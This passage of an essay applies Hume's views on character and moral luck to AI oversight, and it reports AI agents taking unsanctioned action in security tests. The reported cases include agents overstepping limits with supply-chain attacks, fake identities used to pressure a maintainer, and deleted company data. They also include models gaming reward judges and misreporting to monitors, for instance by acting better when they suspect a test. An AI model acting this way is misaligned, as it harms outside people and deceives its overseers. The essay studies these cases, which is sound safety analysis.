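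Judging in advance can also make some mistakes more likely, because people often like a flattering answer until they see where it leads. Other researchers have proposed discouraging flattery by showing overseers a simulated outcome before they rate an answer. For very capable systems, Farquhar and colleagues think it is safer to keep judging in advance and deal with flattery in other ways.

### Pleasing the judge

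Rewarding steps requires a judge of steps, and a model may learn to satisfy the judge instead of taking good steps. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found that models trained only on a step-judge's score could score above 0.9 out of 1 while solving fewer than 4% of the problems, and that about 43% of the gain in score came from style. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) traces the weakness to judges that give too much credit to plausible but wrong steps.

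This can happen even when the reward does not come from a learned judge. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a very small language model on the same kind of school problems that Uesato and colleagues used. They rewarded a step if its calculation matched one in a reference solution. They checked final answers on 1,319 problems and whether the whole reasoning was sound on 45.

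| Reward | Right answers | Sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 33.1% | 56% |
| Results only | 53.8% | 40% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% results | 61.1% | 60% |

Rewarding only steps produced the most correct answers but the fewest sound solutions, although the paper's abstract claims that it made the reasoning more valid. The model wrote too many steps, some of which repeated or contradicted others. Each step could match the reference calculation even when the solution as a whole was incoherent. The percentages are rough because there were only 45 problems, but the gap between 10 sound solutions (22%) and 27 (60%) is large.

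The danger is greater if the steps are the model's own account of its reasons. Lightman and colleagues thought that rewarding reasoning that people endorse would be safer than relying on results, but METR praised OpenAI for not training GPT-5.6 Sol against its written reasoning, because doing so could push a model to hide its intentions. Both views can be right. Rewarding correct algebra gives a model little reason to hide anything, but penalising any mention of a plan to cheat may remove the mention without removing the plan. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

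Hume valued actions as signs of character, but a sign can become less reliable when people are rewarded for showing it. If a town paid doctors for looking concerned, their expressions would soon be poor evidence of who was kind.

Defenders of process-based training can reply that results can be gamed too, as GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts show. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes another case, in which researchers rewarded a model for giving the most common answer among its own 16 attempts instead of a known right answer. This worked for a while, but after 150 rounds the model was giving identical wrong answers, which earned the maximum reward. The question is then which check is harder to fool in a given task. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates result-judges as more resistant because they rely on known right answers, while step-judges tend to reward padding. DeepSeek avoided learned judges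 of either kind in mathematics and coding, where fixed rules could check the answer.

Rewarding steps works better when the judge of those steps is better. In the *ScalePRM* experiments, a model trained with a judge that wrote out its reasons before each verdict averaged 41.1% on three sets of mathematics problems. The average was 34% when the judge gave no reasons, and 38% when the model learned from known right answers instead.

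Developers can also combine the two rewards. *VeriGate* (2026) aims to do this because checking the final answer is reliable but gives little feedback, while a model trained to judge steps gives a lot of feedback but may be biased. In Palandye and colleagues' experiment, a small reward for results restored sound reasoning with little loss of right answers. But the proportions matter, since a mixture of 10% steps and 90% results produced 49.3% right answers, fewer than results alone.

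Uesato and colleagues suggest rewarding results where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and steps elsewhere. A developer could reward a program that designs computer chips for the power and space its designs save, without understanding each decision. But a correct answer to a factual question is of limited use if the reader can't see what supports it, so the steps matter there too. The rule seems sensible, and it implies that the mathematics experiments show less about other tasks than they appear to, because few other tasks have answers that a program can check so easily. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests were supposed to be a reliable and complete measure of success in coding, but they were not complete enough to exclude cheating.

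Where nobody has such a measure, results can still help in choosing the overseer. Suppose an overseer approves 1,000 plans in advance and only 300 of them work. Her employers have good reason to doubt her judgment and to retrain or replace her, even though no plan's reward depended on its result. They are using results as Hume's gardener uses many seasons, to learn which trees are good. But if they kept replacing overseers until the approved plans had the best measured results, they might end up with one who approves of undetected cheating. That would slowly bring back the incentive that MONA removes.

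## What does an AI system's conduct show when no harm follows?

A developer can choose a good overseer and a sensible reward and still not know what a trained model will do when strangers use it. Developers therefore test models before release, usually in conditions where a mistake can't hurt anyone. A model in such a test is somewhat like Hume's prisoner, except that the test conditions may be restraining a bad disposition. Hume's theory implies that a cruel man who spends his life in chains is still cruel. By the same reasoning, testing a dangerous model where it can't do harm shouldn't make it any better. In 2026 testers and developers had to judge several models that did alarming things but caused little or no harm.

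### An attack on simulated targets

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested before release. AISI gave the model a simulated hacking exercise and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra went beyond the systems it was meant to work on and completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs. Such an attack hides harmful code in software that other people rely on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Nobody had asked for such an attack, and none of the runs touched a real system.

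None of the three models did any damage, but few people would call them equal, as we would have to if we judged them by their results. An airline wouldn't let a pilot carry passengers just because nobody died when he crashed the flight simulator. It uses the simulator because crashes there are harmless and still show how he flies.

It is harder to say which disposition the runs reveal. AISI reworded the instructions to confine the exercise to certain local systems, but Help Net Security reports that Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first. When an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, it sometimes treated this as approval, even when its own written reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. Acting on such a reply is not the same as getting a person's permission. Still, a human refusal might have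 stopped Astra, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so nobody had the chance to refuse.

OpenAI's own tests suggest the opposite. In its safety report on Astra, OpenAI calls the model better aligned than Sol, meaning roughly that it more reliably does what its developers intend. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks that staff had given to Codex, the company's coding assistant, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

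Both findings can be true, because OpenAI and AISI averaged over different circumstances, as Hume's followers do when they disagree about whether a trait is useful. Suppose that Sol does something seriously wrong in 2 of every 1,000 ordinary tasks and Astra in 1. These figures are invented, but in AISI's test of hacking exercises without filters, the figures were 63 for Sol and 292 for Astra. If we count every wrong equally, Astra has the worse overall record once hacking exercises make up more than one task in 230, so a small share of unusual cases can reverse the ranking. A company that wants help with its accounts may reasonably prefer Astra, while a tester who plans to switch off the filters should prefer Sol.

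### A maintainer refuses the code

In July 2026, AISI found similar behaviour outside a simulation. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

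In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts, to approve the code. The maintainer refused. A member of the public who received suspicious code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI's investigation has found no real-world harm.

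In the simulated test of Astra, the reviewer was less careful. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the model deceived the reviewer, who approved the code. Astra's attack therefore succeeded where it could hurt nobody, while Mythos 5's failed where it could have hurt people, and the difference depended largely on the reviewers. The maintainer's refusal shows that the maintainer was careful, but Mythos 5 deserves no credit for it.

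AISI judged the case similarly. It treated the incident as serious although the worst attempts had failed, and noted that several had failed only by a narrow margin, "resting on human vigilance" and not on any technical barrier. It decided to tighten its control of internet access, monitor tests while they run, and audit past tests for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed.

Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) went wrong, as did one of the 35 with Sol (3%), whose two actions came from that single run. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left behind instructions and accounts that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt also suggested that the agent could not solve the exercise within its permitted scope. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards transgression, but says this can't be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved the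 same way when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

A later experiment separated the model's disposition from its circumstances more cleanly. Anthropic restarted the recorded incident many times from one point. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, against 0–13% for three other models under similar conditions. Every model had the same opportunity, so the difference lies in the models. Hume's visitor can't run a test like this, because she would have to put the town doctor in the prisoner's cell, return him to the same moment a hundred times, and count how often he shared his bread.

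### Real organisations reached by mistake

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a separate set of cases, disclosed on 30 July, in which a misconfigured test environment gave models unintended internet access. They were working on hacking exercises, and their instructions stated that they had no internet connection. The models reached the systems of real organisations.

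In its fuller assessment, Anthropic (2026) describes four incidents, one of which it found only in August. In the worst, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database with credentials that one of those systems had leaked. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with a similar name, downloaded its users' data and deleted records.

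These cases did some harm, but luck limited it. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to see whether they are dangerous, and the site that hosted the package removed it within an hour. The same conduct could have done far more harm to less careful users.

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models, including Mythos 5, kept writing that they were in a simulation, so they seemed to have attacked real targets by mistake. In September Anthropic withdrew this explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Mythos 5 believed based on what the model had said.

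Its new explanation names two faults. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a readiness to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm. To test for biased reasoning, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation. The copies classed 79% as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence that way in only about 1% of its actions.

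Researchers then edited the record to make the environment look more real. At one point this raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time. It stopped taking the original route only when the record stated outright that the target was on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Going ahead despite such a suspicion is not merely bad luck, just as we would not call an actor merely unlucky if he noticed that the blade looked sharp and performed the scene without checking it.

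Opus 4.7 seems to have had a different fault. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. It failed to check, a little like Smith's careless stone-thrower.

A third model, which Anthropic uses only for research, recognised a real company near the end of its run, declared it out of scope and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from the same point for up to ten further actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of replays, so the original run alone is weak evidence that the model has a conscience.

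How much this matters depends on whether the model's decisions are independent of one another. If it had a fresh 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have stopped within a hundred actions 43% of the time and within five hundred 94% of the time. If whatever kept it going at one point would also keep it going at the next, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is true. Either way, luck affected the model's conduct as well as the results, so following Hume's advice to treat actions as signs of a disposition requires looking at more than one action here. The replays are also imperfect evidence, because they begin after the model has done harmful things and another model simulates the outside world's responses.

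### A release that OpenAI cancelled

A company can also act on a bad tendency before anyone outside has encountered it. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico links the decision to the kind of behaviour that AISI had found in GPT-6 Astra.

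OpenAI didn't need to decide whether GPT-6.1 Astra deserved blame, just as a gardener who won't plant a tree that became diseased in the nursery is predicting its fruit rather than punishing it. Hume's reason for praising the prisoner is less practical, since he would esteem the man even if nobody could ever release him. When a company can release a model to millions of people, it usually has to decide first whether to do so, and a good record in harmless tests is one of the few grounds it has for that decision.

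### When a model suspects a test

These tests are useful only if the model behaves in them roughly as it would elsewhere. AISI considered this the main limitation of its results on Astra, because the model may have noticed signs that its environment was simulated. OpenAI also acknowledges that a model's awareness of being evaluated limits what its own tests can establish. The problem may be growing. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's report that the successor GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of such awareness than GPT-6 Astra and did about as well on most alignment tests.

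A model may behave better when it suspects a test, as drivers do when they see a police car. Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 20% of the time otherwise, and that it suspects a test in 90% of test runs and 10% of real uses. It will misbehave in 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9% of test runs and 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.1% of real uses. If a new version suspects a test in 99% of test runs and is otherwise unchanged, its measured rate falls to about 1.2%. It looks safer although its disposition is the same. For this reason, thezvi takes similar scores from a more suspicious model as a sign that the model has got worse.

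Suspecting that it is in a simulation can also make a model behave worse, because an attack there hurts nobody. Anthropic rebuilt part of the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and found that the model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did such things about 30% of the time, and only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. A person who shoots at figures in a video game shows no wish to kill anybody, so the 30% figure might be weak evidence of how these models treat real people.

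The excuse is weaker for Mythos 5. In a follow-up published in October, AISI edited the model's summary of its own progress to say that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that the model attacked as often as before. It sometimes agreed that the attack would be harmful and then carried it out. When it reasoned wrongly about the target, it consistently erred towards concluding that the target was simulated. We would begin to doubt that a shopkeeper was merely bad at arithmetic if all his mistakes favoured the till.

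That evidence is limited because the follow-up was also a test, and the model may have treated the information about a real person as part of the scenario. AISI studied only hacking exercises, and says written reasoning is not enough to establish why a model acted as it did.

Written reasoning can also mislead human or automated monitors. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When researchers described their question as a private note that operators would not read, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers, compared with 13% otherwise. The gap is small enough to leave room for doubt, but one would expect it if the model adapted some answers to its audience.

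### Does a model have a character?

So far "disposition" has meant only a tendency to do certain things in certain circumstances. Hume meant more when he praised people, because he held that virtue and vice are qualities of mind. If a model has no mind, the most we can say is that it has dangerous tendencies, as a bridge may tend to sway.

*Artificial intelligence as a moral agent* describes the classical view that only rational, autonomous beings with intentions can be responsible for what they do. *Digital me ontology and ethics* (2020) sets out a related argument that an artificial system lacks inner mental states, so it can't acquire moral qualities however closely it behaves like a person. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders disagree. They accept a "mind-less morality" that doesn't require consciousness or free will, in which we describe agents at a fairly abstract level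 and ask whether a system shares the relevant features of human moral agents.

Hume's text gives little support to Floridi and Sanders's view. Chamberlain and Qu disagree about whether a virtue has to last, but both explain virtue in terms of perceptions, which for Hume include desires and feelings. If nothing in a model counts as a feeling, the model isn't kind or cruel on either reading, though it may act as a kind or cruel person would.

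Someone who thinks that models have something like character can point to consistent differences between them. In the same situation, Mythos 5 began an attack far more often than three other models did, and Anthropic found milder forms of both biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier models. These patterns help predict what a model will do, which is one reason we judge character.

Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the last thing it had received was a reminder from researchers of which systems were in scope. When it had taken three more turns since the reminder, it stopped only 40% of the time. A regard for other people's property that fades in three turns hardly seems a "durable principle of the mind". But people also get carried away by what they are doing, and we sometimes call that a lasting fault. If a model can have faults, a steady tendency to lose sight of warnings would be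 a lasting fault too.

The internal research model raises a doubt similar to the one about Enoch and Marmor's drivers, because more than one disposition would explain its conduct. When Anthropic told the model that it could end a task without penalty if its environment had failed, it gave up every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone. It may have had a reckless disposition that the easy exit hid. Or it may be otherwise moderate, and the original exercise made it look reckless by offering no exit. Only further trials can show which explanation is right.

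*Stoic Ethics for Artificial Agents* (2017) applies the idea of moral luck to AI. It argues that luck is a problem for act utilitarianism, which judges each action by its results, because unforeseen events can turn a sensible action into a wrong one. Virtue ethics avoids the problem by asking whether the agent acted with virtues such as courage and justice, whatever happened afterwards. The Stoics also held that virtue is always within a person's control.

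The part about results carries over to machines quite well, and the airline uses much the same reasoning about its pilot, but the part about control does not carry over. A model's dispositions come from training that other people designed, so they seem to be entirely a matter of what Nagel calls constitutive luck. Hume could accept this, since he never required people to have chosen their characters. But anyone who thinks that blame requires control has a strong reason to look beyond the model to the people who made and tested it.

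### Who should answer for the conduct?

Some writers fear a "responsibility gap", in which an autonomous system causes harm, the system can't be responsible for it, and the people involved can't be either because they didn't control what it did. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that autonomous AI creates no such gap.

The incidents of 2026 partly support this, because people had made identifiable choices in each. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and didn't review that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. OpenAI says the instructions for the same test named the permitted networks and several forbidden systems but didn't explain how agents could and couldn't use the internet. The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely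 unsurprising", given that AISI had allowed internet access and removed the filters.

Whether or not the attacks were surprising, the testers aren't solely responsible for them. Anthropic believes that its own incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environment had been isolated as intended, but it still insists that Claude should behave well when other safeguards fail. Even when people are at fault for failing to contain a system, it still matters how dangerous the system is.

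Under a negligence rule, a defendant pays for an accident only if he failed to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability he pays if his activity caused the harm, even if he was careful. Smith's frightened horse is an early example of strict liability, because the rider often had to pay by law although he had been as careful as sensible people are.

Suppose a safeguard costs a developer £3 million and reduces the chance of a £100 million accident from 10% to 2%. A developer that skips the safeguard can expect to pay £10 million on average under either negligence or strict liability. One that buys it pays only the £3 million under negligence, and £5 million on average under strict liability, because it is still liable if the accident happens. Either rule gives the developer a reason to be careful. Under strict liability, courts don't have to work out how careful a complicated company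 was, but the company may have to pay for bad luck.

Both rules fail if the company can't pay for the accident. With only £20 million to lose, it would risk an average loss of £2 million by skipping a £3 million safeguard. Neither rule helps much in the maintainer's case. Negligence depends on conduct, but a person who sues for it normally has to show damage, which the maintainer's refusal prevented. *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013) argues that some reckless driving is morally as bad as manslaughter even if the driver hits nobody, because he has accepted the risk of killing someone. To apply that standard to AI developers, a regulator would have to judge their tests and safeguards without waiting for an accident.

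Smith's town had a practical reason not to do this, because people rarely report a stone that hits nobody. AI systems leave better evidence. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for others and found none as severe. A regulator with access to such records could in principle treat a harmless attack and a harmful one alike, as Russell wanted.

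But the developer usually holds the records and decides how thoroughly to search them. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed the fourth incident. If a company were fined for every harmless attack it found in its own records, it would have a reason to search less thoroughly. A regulator might therefore punish a failure to search or report more severely than an attack that the company reports before anyone is hurt.
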